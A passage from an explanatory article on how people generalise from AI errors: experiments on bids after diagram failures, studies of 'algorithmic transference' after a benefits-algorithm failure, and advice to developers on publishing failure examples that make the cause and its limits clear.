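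Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether errors match people's expectations and whether their pattern is clear. A calculator is very unlike a person because it excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. Failures on simple diagrams go against expectations, but participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, so the pattern was easy to spot in both groups. The two groups bid about the same, as they should have if clarity matters more than matching expectations.

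The experiment did not test this explanation, because both patterns were equally clear. The researchers propose a follow-up with errors that are random or have an obscure cause, such as unusual characters in a label. They would also tell some participants what the pattern is.

Average bids also can't show whether people learned the pattern, because someone who learned it should bid less for some diagrams and more for others. To find out, researchers would need to compare each group's bids for simple and complex diagrams.

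Errors on easy tasks did matter in two secondary results. They lowered participants' general expectations of AI's usefulness slightly more than errors on hard tasks did. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who follow AI may already expect it to fail at some easy tasks, while others may still judge it as they would a person. The second result held after a correction for multiple comparisons, but it came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

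### Holding one system's failure against another

In 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (*Algorithmic Transference*, 2023) tested whether people who learn that one system has failed expect other systems to fail too. In one study, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman whose home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky, and the second group did the same for another person. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

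People with a background in technology showed a similar gap. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that algorithms are much alike. In another study, they told some participants that different states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. Telling them this lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 rating for a second person.

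None of the studies in the article included a group that did not read about a failure, so part of the gap may reflect an already low opinion of government algorithms. The statement about contractors is better evidence that people were generalising from the failure, because it mainly affects whether a failure in one state is relevant to another. Ratings were also lower when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help, but people may simply expect fewer errors when someone checks the algorithm's work.

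Later research suggests the same. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two experiments on moral wrongdoing by AI. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), seeing one AI do harm lowered people's trust in all AI systems more than seeing one person do harm lowered their trust in all people. The same article describes a study in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms for other predictions.

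People may be slower to change their minds about a single system with many uses. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research in which people based their expectations of such a system on their earlier experiences with it and adjusted them only cautiously from one task to another. A failure example from one task might then have little effect on how people use the system for another, which would be a problem if the system has the same weakness on both.

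People who see one AI system fail are sometimes right to expect the same failure from other systems, since models from different companies can share a weakness such as miscounting objects in pictures. But two benefits algorithms from different contractors may have no weaknesses in common.

### Showing where the failure stops

Suppose the diagram tool fails when a label contains an accented letter. The developer publishes an example in which the tool got a three-box diagram wrong because one box was labelled "Café". Many users will notice how simple the diagram is and overlook the accent. They may conclude that the tool is certain to fail on a seven-box diagram too.

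To prevent this, the example has to show what caused the failure. The developer could include the same diagram drawn correctly with the label "Cafe", which would identify the accent as the cause. A correct seven-box diagram without accents would show that complexity is not the problem. Users who assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI need to see both.

The developer should also state the error rates with and without accents, and name the versions tested so that users don't apply the lesson to other tools or later versions. Users must be able to tell easily whether the description fits a new case. They can recognise an accent at a glance, but people who learned about GPT-3.5's strengths seem to have mistaken questions about moral scenarios for sociology questions.

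A developer who doesn't know why the tool failed can rerun the failed case, changing one feature at a time. If the tool sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds on the same input, the error may be partly random, and the overall error rate would be more useful to users than a failure example.
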